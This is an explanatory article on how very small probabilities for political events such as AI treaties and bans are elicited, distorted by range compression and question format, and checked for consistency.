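# Eliciting and scoring very small probabilities for political and social events

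## What a forecast of one percent or less says

A probability forecast assigns a number to an event, from 0 (impossible) to 1, or 100% (certain). Governments, companies and researchers collect these forecasts for wars, elections, epidemics and laws, from people and increasingly from AI models. Elicitation is the procedure for obtaining them, including the wording of the question, the answer format and the incentives. Some of the most consequential questions concern events that look very unlikely, such as a treaty that bans a technology or an order that halts its development. The probabilities of such events are called tail probabilities, and the cut-off used here is 5%. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), a paper on forecasting with AI models, put the range in which forecasters had proved useful at roughly 5% to 95%, so tail probabilities fall below that range.

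### The parts of a forecast

A forecaster might be asked for the probability that a binding international treaty restricting artificial intelligence will enter into force by the end of 2026. This question has an event and a deadline, but it also needs resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether it counts as Yes or No. Much of the probability depends on these criteria, even though they can look like minor details.

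The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Under Article 30, five signatories, including at least three member states, must consent to be bound. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month waiting period. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union, which the Council of Europe (2026) dates to 15 May. Because of the waiting period, the convention needed its fifth ratification by the end of August to take effect in 2026. The chance that it will take effect by 31 December 2026 is therefore practically zero, whatever its longer-term prospects, but the question would still be open with a 2030 deadline.

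Reasonable people could disagree about whether the convention would count as "restricting" AI. It requires its parties to take measures against the risks of AI systems, but on prohibitions Article 16 only requires them to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban". If the question writer doesn't define "restricting", two forecasters who expect the same events may give very different probabilities.

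Good criteria also name a source. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), a news item on an AI auditing firm's website, stated that the convention had passed its ratification threshold and would enter into force that November. It lists the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova as having ratified, but the Dutch register shows no ratification by any of them. A question that accepted press reports as evidence could have resolved Yes because of that page, and such errors matter a great deal when probabilities are very small. If one question in 200 is mistakenly resolved Yes, an event with a true chance of 0.1% will appear to happen about 0.6% of the time.

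The play-money prediction market *Will 1 or more countries ratify the TAISC AI Treaty*, about a proposed AI treaty, is more carefully drafted. Signing without ratifying does not count, and any doubt is settled by the records of the depositary, the office that keeps a treaty's official papers. A commenter still asked whether a different treaty with equal or stricter requirements would count. The word "countries" could also cause problems, because the only ratification of the Council of Europe's convention came from the European Union, which is not a country.

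### Percentages, odds and log-odds

People can express the same small chance as a probability, as odds or as log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens, p, divided by the probability that it does not, 1 − p. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds.

| Probability | 1 in N | Odds against | Log-odds (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 9 to 1 | −2.20 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 99 to 1 | −4.60 |
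| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 999 to 1 | −6.91 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 to 1 | −9.21 |

Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% differ by 0.9 percentage points, less than 50% and 51% do. In log-odds they differ by 2.31, about as much as 50% and 91% do. Log-odds are the better guide to how much the difference matters for a decision, because most decisions about rare events depend on ratios.

Suppose a company sells a product that a treaty might ban. A ban within five years would cost the company $50 million, but it could avoid the whole loss by redesigning the product now for $200,000. A company that goes by expected losses would pay for the redesign if the chance of a ban were 1%, because the expected loss would be $500,000. It would not if the chance were 0.1%, because the expected loss would be only $50,000. The redesign breaks even at a 0.4% chance, which a forecaster can't enter on a form that accepts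 only whole percentages.

The same problem arises on a larger scale in the regulation of dangerous technologies. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) describes an argument from some advocates of the precautionary principle. (The XPT was the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity.) They argue that if forecasters cannot tell a 0.001% risk of catastrophe from a 0.000001% risk, regulators should treat the smaller number as if it were the larger. Stan Pinsent, commenting on the institute's post, replied that people who should say 0.000001% probably say 0.001% far more often than the reverse. If he is right, the precautionary rule adds a safety margin to forecasts that already tend to be too high. The institute proposed treating the matter as an empirical question, which seems right.

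For some risks, such small probabilities come from counting past cases. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, give the annual risk of death in the United States as 1 in 3.5 million for terrorist attacks and 1 in 8 million for floods. Nobody can count past AI bans in this way. A probability for a unique event expresses a degree of belief, given the evidence, and John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes doubted that such numbers mean much. One answer is that every event is unique in some respect, and even the flood figure depends on which past cases one chooses to count.

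A more practical answer is that words convey probabilities less clearly than numbers do. In 1961 the American joint chiefs of staff put the chance that an invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs would succeed at about 30%, and told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report meant "not too good", but according to the account that Mellers and colleagues retell, Kennedy took it to mean something better. Words are even less precise for very small probabilities. The lowest step on the seven-step scale that the US National Intelligence Council recommended in 2015 is "Remote", which an analyst would naturally use for both 1% and 0.1%.

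### Calibration and discrimination

A single outcome is almost no evidence of whether a forecast of 1% was good. Many forecasts together can be assessed for calibration and discrimination, and a forecaster can have either without the other. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about one in a hundred of the events they give 1% happens. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not.

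Suppose a forecaster answers 1% to each of 1,000 questions about unlikely events, and ten of the events happen. She is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because she gave those ten events the same probability as the rest. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, call such a person a base rate judge, someone who reports only how often events of a kind happen. Her forecasts would be useful to an insurer who covered all 1,000 events, but not to anyone deciding which ten to prepare for.

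A second forecaster gives 20% to each of the ten events that happen and 10% to each of the other 990. His discrimination is perfect, but his probabilities add up to 101 expected events, and only ten occurred. With a long enough record, a reader could rescale his probabilities into excellent forecasts, but no rescaling would fix the first forecaster's.

To reduce performance to a single figure, tournaments use a scoring rule, a formula that turns the stated probability and the outcome into points.

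### Why a number may be small

A forecast of 1% can mean that the event itself is improbable, that little time remains, or that the criteria are hard to meet. Two questions on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events, show the difference. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* is about whether the United States and China will both sign such a treaty. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* is about whether both will be party to one, which normally requires ratification as well as a signature. The forecasts in late 2024 were as follows.

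| By | Both sign | Both are party |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1% | 1% |
| 2030 | 35% | 20% |
| 2035 | 58% | 30% |
| 2040 | 70% | 37% |

Each column shows how the forecast changes with the window. The 1% in the top row came from forecasters who gave the same event a one in five chance by 2030. They thought it very unlikely in the few weeks that were left, and on 1 January 2025 Metaculus resolved that part of the "party" question as No. So the 1% was not evidence that they regarded a treaty as fanciful. Converting a probability from one window to another requires a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time.

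Comparing the forecasts across a row shows the effect of the criteria. The chance of being party to a treaty by 2040 is roughly half the chance of signing one. This comparison is loose because each question drew only a couple of dozen forecasters, who may not have been the same people. In the top row, the two forecasts are equal. Being party to a treaty in those last weeks should also have been less likely than signing one, but forecasts given in whole percentages can't show differences below 1%.

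A better example of an event that forecasters consider improbable in itself comes from Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition* (2021), which concerns lethal autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. In October 2025 the forecast was 5%. The deadline was still more than five years away and a signature would have been enough, so a short window or strict criteria can't explain much of why the forecast was so low. It mostly reflects a judgment about the American government. That judgment can change, as the forecast was 11% about a year earlier.

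Most real questions mix the three, but a reader can often separate them by asking how the forecast would change if the question allowed twenty more years or required only a signature. If it would barely change in either case, the forecaster thinks the event itself is improbable.

### Treaties, bans and pauses as hard cases

Political decisions to restrict a technology are harder to forecast than most unlikely events, because there are few precedents and it is not obvious which ones belong together. Merkle and Hartman point out that a base rate makes sense for rainy days, or for months of conflict between two particular countries, but much less sense for a mixed collection of questions. Nuclear test bans, landmine treaties and moratoria on genetic research are a collection of this kind.

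The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons run by consensus, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the complaint that this has let some participants block progress. Forecasting the result of such talks means predicting what the most reluctant participant will do, and the average attitude of the rest may hardly matter. A long stalemate is also weaker evidence that talks will keep failing than it seems, because an election in one capital, or an accident that frightens the public, can remove an obstacle that stood for a decade.

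A forecast also depends on how the question is worded. According to SIPRI, the expert group in those talks has adopted no formal definition of an autonomous weapon, and its draft description would leave out AI systems that only advise on targets. A treaty could pass and still not cover much of what newspapers call AI weapons. Even a finished event can be hard to classify. On 21 November 2026 a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether they would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) presented the outcome as a shortfall and attributed it to American and Russian opposition. But agreeing to start work is also a step forward, so a loosely worded question about "progress towards a treaty" would have had no clear answer.

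### Two opposite errors

People err in both directions about very small chances, but the Forecasting Research Institute and Morris write that in most situations they underweight a very unlikely event or treat its probability as 0%. A forecast does not necessarily help. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* warns that decision-makers given a forecast of 3% may assume that the event will not happen, and that a reassuring number can encourage riskier behaviour. Often nobody asks about the event at all. The paper remarks that an unasked question carries an implicit probability of perhaps one in ten million, while some people would put the same event at one in ten.

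When people are asked about a remote possibility, they make the opposite error. Thinking about it leads them to overweight it and state a probability much higher than the real one. The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris call this a "Heisenberg effect", after the physicist whose name is associated with the idea that measuring something disturbs it.

Either error can reverse the decision of the company with the threatened product. If the true chance of a ban is 1% and the board hears "it won't happen", the company saves $200,000 but still faces an expected loss of $500,000. If the true chance is 0.1% but asking for a forecast raises the estimate to 2%, the company spends $200,000 to avoid an expected loss of $50,000. Neglect is more likely in plans made without a forecast. Published forecasts all come from people or models that had to answer a question, so inflation is the first error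 to suspect in them.

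## Range compression: why small chances are stated as larger ones

People's probability estimates usually show range compression, which means they cover a narrower range than the true probabilities do. This happens because people overstate small chances and understate large ones.

### A straight line in log-odds

In 2012 Zhang and Maloney proposed that the log-odds people state are a straight-line function of the true log-odds. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* (2025) uses their formula in this form:

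log-odds(stated) = γ × log-odds(true) + (1 − γ) × log-odds(p₀)

The slope, γ, is 1 for someone who reports probabilities without distortion. A slope below 1 compresses the differences between probabilities, and a slope above 1 exaggerates them. The fixed point, p₀, is the one probability that is reported accurately whatever the slope.

If the fixed point is 50%, its log-odds are zero and the second term drops out, so the stated log-odds are the slope times the true log-odds. With a slope of 0.7, the log-odds of a true 0.1% chance shrink from −6.91 to −4.83, which is a stated chance of about 0.8%. The log-odds of a true 1% chance shrink from −4.60 to −3.22, which is a stated chance of about 3.9%. The table gives the stated chance for three slopes.

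| True chance | Slope 0.9 | Slope 0.7 | Slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 18% | 25% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 3.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.025% | 0.16% | 1.0% |

The rarer the event, the larger the multiple by which people overstate its chance. With a slope of 0.7, the stated chance is almost twice the true one at 10% and about eight times the true one at 0.1%. For the company with the threatened product, a 0.1% chance of a ban would be stated as about 0.8%, which is above the 0.4% at which a redesign breaks even.

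### Rare causes of death

The best-known evidence of compression comes from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). The researchers recruited 74 people through a campus newspaper in Oregon. They told 40 of them that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. Everyone then estimated the yearly deaths from 40 other causes. The researchers dropped four people with extreme answers and averaged the remaining answers with geometric means, which limit the influence of a few huge numbers.

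| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Estimate, car-accident group | Estimate, electrocution group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Heart disease killed 369,000 times as many people as botulism. The ratio was 68 in the first group's estimates and 244 in the second group's.

The first group tended to overestimate causes of death that killed fewer than roughly 800 people a year and underestimate those that killed more. In the second group, the switch came at roughly 250. In a population of 205 million, 800 deaths is an annual risk of about 0.0004%, so the fixed point in this task was far below 50%. People seem to have compressed their answers towards the middle of the range they had in mind. The figure they started from probably shifted that range, since the group that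 started from 50,000 gave the higher estimate for 34 of the 41 causes. A fixed point of 50% is therefore an assumption, though a reasonable one for a single yes-or-no question.

Publicity added a second error: it led people to overestimate heavily reported causes of death relative to others of similar frequency. Over 184 days, the local newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although homicide was rarer. Lichtenstein and colleagues told another group of 30 students about the effects of publicity and vivid memories and asked them to resist these, but the students' judgments were no better. This is discouraging for political forecasts, since events that get forecasting questions have usually been in the news.

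### Random error and self-doubt

Random error in judgment may be enough to cause compression. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.1%, and a forecaster says 1% half the time and 0.01% the other half. Her average answer is about 0.5%, five times the true chance. Her high and low errors are almost equally large in log-odds, but a probability can't fall below zero, so the low errors are much smaller in percentage points and don't cancel the high ones. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, showed that a model that adds random error to perfectly calibrated judgments can reproduce the usual experimental patterns.

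Such noise raises the average answer but doesn't change the median. People who know that their judgment is noisy may also hedge towards a default answer, which moves the median too. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, tested this with 500 online participants. A computer picked one of two bags of red and blue balls, with a known chance of picking each, and showed the participant one or more balls drawn from it. The participant then stated the probability that it was bag A. The correct answer is given by Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Participants also stated, as a percentage, how sure they were that the best possible answer lay within one percentage point of theirs. Their cognitive uncertainty is 100% minus that percentage.

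The log-odds slope was 0.55 for participants who reported no uncertainty and about 0.34 at 50% uncertainty. People drifted towards a default close to 50%. Enke and Graeber also made the task harder by replacing some of its numbers with small sums, which raised reported uncertainty by 48% and compressed the answers further. Because they assigned the harder version at random, this is better evidence that uncertainty causes compression than the correlation between the two.

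Self-doubt can't fully explain the compression, because people who reported no doubt still compressed their answers strongly, with a slope of 0.55. The slopes are also unreliable for chances below 1%, because the analysis counted every answer of 0% as 1%. The pattern also appears outside questions about bags of balls. Enke and Graeber asked 1,000 people for the chance that an investment in the American stock market would be worth less than a given amount a year later. Those who were less sure of their answers overstated the historically rare outcomes more.

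When a published forecast is corrected with a slope estimated in such an experiment, the direction of the correction is easier to defend than its size. If the fixed point stays at 50%, a stated 4% corresponds to a true chance of 1.1% with a slope of 0.7, 0.3% with a slope of 0.55 and 0.009% with a slope of 0.34. A correction that varies a hundredfold across plausible slopes is not much use. Bag-of-balls experiments also don't measure the slope for questions about treaties.

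### "Fifty-fifty", equal splits and round numbers

Some of the excess comes from answers that aren't meant as probabilities. In surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, unexpectedly many respondents answer 50. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) found in two studies that the extra 50s appeared when people could write any number and disappeared when they chose from a scale with marked options. They suggest that people write 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", an expression for having no idea.

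A few answers of 50% can greatly raise the average. If nine people say 1% and a tenth says 50%, the average is 5.9%, though the median is still 1% and the outlier is easy to see in the individual answers. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, treated the surplus 50s as a sign of uncertainty and looked at how to redistribute them over other values. These answers probably matter more in public surveys than among practised forecasters, who have learned to use the rest of the scale.

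People with little information may also start by giving every listed outcome the same chance, then adjust too little. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest this explanation for their finding that stated probabilities lean towards an equal split over whatever events the analyst has listed. A yes-or-no question about whether a ban will pass has two outcomes, so the starting point is 50%, and a forecaster who adjusts most of the way to 1% may still stop at 5%. If the ban were one of ten listed outcomes, the starting point would be 10%.

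It is less clear how far this effect extends. Fox and Rottenstreich reported in 2003 that people gave different answers depending on whether the wording suggested two possibilities (Sunday will or won't be the hottest day of the week) or seven (one for each day). *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of that work, supported the effect but found it more dependent on context than expected. Enke and Graeber got mixed results when they raised the number of possible outcomes in their tasks from two to ten.

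Rounding can also inflate small probabilities when people are unwilling to say 0%. Most percentages in daily life are whole numbers between 1 and 99, so 1% is a natural way to express "almost certainly not". Rounding alone doesn't inflate forecasts, because someone who believes 0.2% would round to 0%. But when people refuse, reasonably, to say 0% about something that could happen, everyone whose belief lies between 0% and 1% says 1%. The same can happen at much smaller probabilities. In his reply to the Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, Pinsent suggested that 0.001% already seems to cover the most unlikely events there are.

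### Where the theories part ways

Several of these explanations fit chances of 10% or 20% about equally well, but their predictions for 0.1% differ widely. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) works out the differences. In its model, the brain stores a probability with some noise, and a person combines this noisy signal with prior expectations to produce a best guess. The distortion then depends on how precisely the brain stores different parts of the probability scale.

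If precision is the same everywhere, the ends of the scale push guesses inwards, and the distortion is greatest at 0 and 1. If the brain stores log-odds instead, precision is highest near the ends. For small amounts of noise and no prior expectation in favour of any value, the average error is then about

2σ² × p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

where σ is the size of the noise in log-odds. For a small p this is close to 2σ² times p, so the person overstates all small chances by the same proportion. With σ at 0.5, a true 1% comes out at about 1.5% and a true 0.1% at about 0.15%. That is far milder than Zhang and Maloney's straight line with a slope of 0.7, where the multiple doubles with each step down. Expectations that favour middling values would add to the distortion.

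A third possibility is that the mind can represent only a limited range of log-odds, as Zhang, Ren and Maloney (2020) propose in *The bounded rationality of probability distortion*. Every chance below the lower limit then feels the same. If someone's lower limit were 1%, they would give the same average answer for 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and rescaling those answers could not recover the difference.

Tong and colleagues tested the theories on data from 86 people who had estimated the percentage of dots of a given colour in an array. A model with uniform precision could not reproduce the pattern of errors, and their model with higher precision near the ends of the scale fitted better than the limited-range model. This is mildly encouraging for eliciting small probabilities. But an array needs at least a thousand dots to show a share of 0.1%, and estimating a share of dots is a different task from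 judging how likely a parliament is to ban something. It is still unclear which theory is right for political events with probabilities below 1%.

### Decision weights and deliberate caution

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 as a theory of choice under risk, concerns what people do with probabilities they already know, though writers on forecasting often cite it as evidence that people inflate small probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris cite it when they describe estimates of tiny probabilities as unstable. A ticket with a 1% chance of winning $20 is worth 20 cents on average. Someone who values it at $1 is acting as if the chance were 5%, and this 5% is his decision weight. If asked for the chance of winning, he will correctly say 1%.

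Decision weights are a concern because they can distort how a reader acts on a forecast, but they do not justify lowering the forecast itself. A reader may receive a figure of 4% for an event with a true chance of 1% and then act as if the chance were 10%.

The two distortions may have a common source. Enke and Graeber ran lottery experiments as well as the ones with bags of balls, and people who were unsure how much a lottery was worth to them responded much less to the odds. Among those who reported no uncertainty, the median choice showed almost no overweighting of small chances. Enke and Graeber conclude that much of what economists have treated as a taste for long shots comes from finding the problem hard. Even if they are right, the size of the distortion in one experiment can't be used to estimate it in the other, because one measures a price and the other a stated belief.

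Deliberate caution can also inflate a reported probability, even when the forecaster's belief isn't compressed. She may believe 0.2% but report 2% because she would rather raise a false alarm than be remembered for dismissing a disaster. Forecasts of likely disasters can help distinguish caution from compression. If a disaster has a 90% chance, the cautious forecaster will report something like 95%, whereas compression with a slope of 0.7 would lower the figure to 82%.

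Concern can also inflate estimates unintentionally. In October 2005, researchers asked for the chance that the H5N1 bird flu virus would start to spread efficiently between people within three years. Most public health experts put it at around 10%, but a group of technology experts gave higher figures. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, favours the explanation that the technology experts had seen how worried the health experts were and assumed that the probability must be high. The health experts had good reason to worry about a 10% chance because they expected so many of those infected to die. Experts who give a low probability may also sound very worried when the subject is advanced AI.

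### The selection artefact

Random error can mislead anyone who tries to measure compression, because the same noisy forecaster can look too moderate or too extreme depending on how the judgments are sorted. Erev and colleagues began with two bodies of research that seemed to contradict each other. Researchers studying how people revise their opinions sorted judgments by the true probability and found them too moderate, while those studying calibration sorted judgments by the stated probability and found them too extreme.

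Suppose a forecaster is given 2,000 questions, half about events with a true chance of 1% and half about events with a true chance of 10%. She mistakes a fifth of each kind for the other.

| | She says 1% | She says 10% |
|---|---|---|
| True chance 1% | 800 questions | 200 questions |
| True chance 10% | 200 questions | 800 questions |

On the 1,000 questions with a true chance of 1%, her average forecast is 2.8%, so she seems to inflate small chances almost threefold. On the 1,000 questions where she said 1%, about eight events should come from the first row and 20 from the second. That is a frequency of 2.8%, so here she seems to understate small chances by the same factor. Over all 2,000 questions, her average forecast and the expected frequency are both 5.5%, so she neither overstates nor understates chances on average. Yet fitting Zhang and Maloney's line to her answers would give a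 slope of 0.6.

The mix of questions also matters. Suppose 10,000 questions have a true chance of 1% and only 1,000 have a true chance of 10%, and she makes mistakes at the same rate. The events she puts at 1% now happen 1.2% of the time, which is nearly right. The events she puts at 10% happen only 3.6% of the time, because most of them have a true chance of 1%. A pool of proposed treaties and bans probably looks more like this one, since most proposals fail.

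Random error doesn't explain all of the compression. Harvey (1997), reviewing the parallel debate about overconfidence, objected that people who attributed overconfidence to random error were using the word for a different phenomenon from the one psychologists had set out to explain. The causes-of-death study sorted its cases by true frequency, the arrangement in which noise looks like compression. But errors that are ten times too high as often as ten times too low cancel out in a geometric mean. The geometric mean for botulism was still 44 times too high in one group and about 190 times too high in the other, so something besides such errors was raising the estimates.

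To show a real bias, a study has to find an effect that noise alone could not produce. If the true chances are known, as with bags of balls or a simulated world, researchers can ask many people the same question, or ask the same people repeatedly, and check whether the median answer is too high. They can also measure how much the answers vary between repetitions and calculate how much apparent compression that variation would create by itself.

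Nobody knows the true chance of a political event, so researchers have to group forecasts by the stated probability. When forecasts are grouped this way, noise makes events with low forecasts happen more often than the forecasts imply. If events forecast at 1% happen clearly less than 1% of the time, forecasters are inflating small chances, because noise alone would have made the events happen more than 1% of the time. If the events happen 2% or 3% of the time, that is weak evidence that forecasters neglect unlikely events, because an unbiased but noisy group would have the same record.

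### When unlikely events become zero

In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, 22 people judged relative frequencies. Most overstated the small ones, but a few understated them, which corresponds to a slope above 1.

Some of the most famous underestimates come from officials. Before Challenger exploded on the 25th space shuttle mission, NASA's official figure was one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, according to Plous in *Overconfidence*. At that rate, the chance of a failure in 25 launches would have been 1 in 4,000, compared with 22% if the risk were 1% per launch. Two months before the Chernobyl accident, a Ukrainian minister put the odds of a meltdown at "one in 10,000 years".

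These cases are striking partly because people remember reassuring figures that preceded a disaster and forget those that didn't. This is an extreme case of selecting forecasts by their outcomes. Both figures also came from organisations with an interest in reassuring people, so they are poor evidence of what a disinterested forecaster would say.

A better-supported reason for neglect is that people often learn about risks from experience. Enke and Graeber report that studies of choices based on experience often find the opposite of the usual overweighting of small chances, and they doubt that their own theory can explain this. Part of the explanation may be that if an event has a 1% chance each year, 82% of people who watch for 20 years will never see it happen. A diplomat who has sat through 20 years of failed talks has seen nothing that distinguishes a 1% yearly chance of success from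 no chance, and she may plan as if the chance were zero unless someone asks her for a number.

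## How the question format and the way of averaging change the number

The form of a question can greatly change the probability people give. The clearest case is a public survey attached to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The researchers asked 912 college graduates for the chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. For the tournament's own participants, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports medians of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting.

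The researchers then asked the same sample again, using a form that listed ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction. The median was now 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than 5%. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

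The answer format and the examples changed together, so we can't tell from the survey how much of the drop came from each. Readers of the institute's announcement suggested separating the two effects by listing the same rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning), or by keeping the 1-in-X format but listing only fairly common events, such as rolling a five (1 in 6).

Some evidence suggests that the examples mattered. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, describes a follow-up in which the researchers removed the rarest examples and several respondents chose the lowest number left. These people may have been ranking extinction as just as unlikely as anything on the list, rather than estimating its probability. If so, 1 in 15 million doesn't measure their belief,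 and 5% probably doesn't either.

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought that the tournament's participants were probably less affected than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but when Karger gave the interview the institute had not tried the second form on either group. Another commenter pointed out that a smaller effect could still be very large. If the experts' 3% median for extinction by AI fell by a factor of only 10,000, it would be 3 in a million.

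Experts may also have had anchors. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts and surveys, four of which gave 5%.

### Answer formats with room below 1%

Forms that accept only whole percentages could ask for answers as "1 in N" instead. A forecaster can then write 1 in 5,000 as easily as 1 in 50, without the decimals in 0.02%. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a guide for people who present risks to the public, suggests frequencies for chances below 1% for this reason.

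But the format also changes how large a chance feels. The same guide reports that people generally see a percentage, such as 5%, as less risky than the equivalent "1 in 20". This may help explain the survey, since someone who wants to say "very unlikely" may be comfortable with 0.1% but think 1 in 1,000 sounds too high and write 1 in 100,000 instead.

People also find "1 in N" hard to use, perhaps because a larger N means a smaller chance. In one test, 207 people (veterans and their relatives, and university staff and students) estimated the chances of six events on four scales, then did so again about two weeks later. The "1 in N" scale did worst on every criterion: its answers agreed least with people's direct rankings of the events, changed most between the two sessions, and were most often missing or invalid.

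The magnifier scale did better in that test. It is an ordinary line from 0% to 100% with a drawing of a magnifying glass that spreads out the part below 1% logarithmically. The median estimate of the chance of having sextuplets was about 1% on an ordinary line and about 0.001% on the magnifier. Estimates for common events, such as catching a cold in the next year, hardly changed. The magnifier let people give smaller estimates for rare events, but they ranked the events by likelihood about equally well on both scales.

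Later work suggests that the magnifier itself lowers estimates. Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues (2005), in *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale*, randomly assigned 463 undergraduates to the magnifier or a standard scale. When the students received no information about the actual risks, those with the magnifier gave lower estimates for common events as well as rare ones. The magnifying glass may partly hint that low answers are expected, as the list of rare events may have done in the extinction survey. Such a hint would move estimates in the right direction for sextuplets, but nobody knows whether it would for a treaty.

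A fully logarithmic scale gives every tenfold step the same space. *The Improbability Scale* proposes reporting the negative base-10 logarithm of the probability, so that 1% becomes 2 and 0.1% becomes 3. Being struck by lightning in a given year scores 5.4, and drawing a royal flush on the next deal scores 5.8. The values are easy to remember, but forecasters have to learn what they mean, and a one-point mistake makes the probability wrong by a factor of ten.

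Stan Pinsent, the commenter who thought people overstate the tiniest risks, suggested that the Forecasting Research Institute ask forecasters to choose an order of magnitude first, such as "between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000", and then narrow it down. They would then settle the most important part of the answer before thinking about exact digits. He gave no test results. However, people who tend to split probability equally over listed outcomes may also drift towards the middle of a list of ranges, so a list that stops at 1 in 1,000 could produce very different answers from one that stops at 1 in 10 million.

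Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend also asking questions in which the researcher fixes the probability and the forecaster supplies the outcome. For example, a researcher might ask a forecaster for the smallest number of ratifications that she thinks a treaty has less than a 1% chance of reaching by 2030. She doesn't have to come up with a small probability herself, but she still needs some sense of what 1% means. The method only works for outcomes that can be measured as quantities, so it can't be used for a yes-or-no question such as whether a ban will pass.

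### Comparisons and consistency checks

Many people have no intuition for small probabilities. Karger retells an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of human extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%. Comparisons with known risks are meant to help. Before giving a number, the forecaster says whether the event is more or less likely than, for example, death by lightning.

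Karger showed his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, how a comparison can improve an estimate. She guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. He told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably killed more people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the roughly 1 in 50,000 that Karger gave as correct. He acknowledged that one success proves little. The comparison worked because lightning and stings are similar enough for her to reason from one to the other. For a political question, the lightning figure would give a forecaster a sense of scale but little evidence about the event itself.

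Karger also mentioned early results from an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking about unlikely events produced more accurate answers than others. The experiment had only a few hundred participants at that point, and Karger was not sure the results would hold up.

Consistency checks compare a forecaster's answers to related questions, so they need no outside facts. A treaty can enter into force for the first time only once, so the chances for 2027, 2028 and 2029 must add up to the chance for the whole period. A forecaster who gives 1% for each year and 1% for the whole period has made a mistake. Karger and colleagues describe a cruder error, in which people give a war in the next three years a lower probability than a war in each of those years. They note the same error with places, when people give war "anywhere" a lower probability than war in each region. Participants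 in the XPT reported seeing forecasts that were higher for 2030 than for 2050, which is impossible if the question is whether the event will have happened by each date.

Pinsent proposed showing forecasters what their answers imply. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% from all biological causes and 0.8% from natural pandemics would see a message that natural pandemics make up 80% of the biological risk. She might then realise that she had meant a share of about 5%, and lower her estimate for natural pandemics.

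The checks show that a forecaster's answers contradict each other, but not which answer is wrong. The forecaster in the treaty example could make her answers consistent by raising the three-year figure to 3% or by lowering each yearly figure to 0.33%. Answers that are all ten times too high will pass most of these checks.

### Listing the routes to an event

The contradictions tend to run in one direction, because an event seems more likely when people consider the separate ways it could happen. This is called unpacking. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained it in 1994 with support theory, in which people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, s, which reflects how much evidence comes to mind, and the judged probability of A as opposed to B is

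s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Listing the routes to A in its description brings more evidence to mind, which increases the support for A, s(A). Suppose "a ban" has a support of 1 and "no ban" has 99, which gives a probability of 1%. If the analyst replaces "a ban" with "a ban after an accident, a ban through a treaty or a ban after a change of government", and each route has a support of 1, the judged probability rises to 3 out of 102, or 2.9%, even though nothing about the world has changed.

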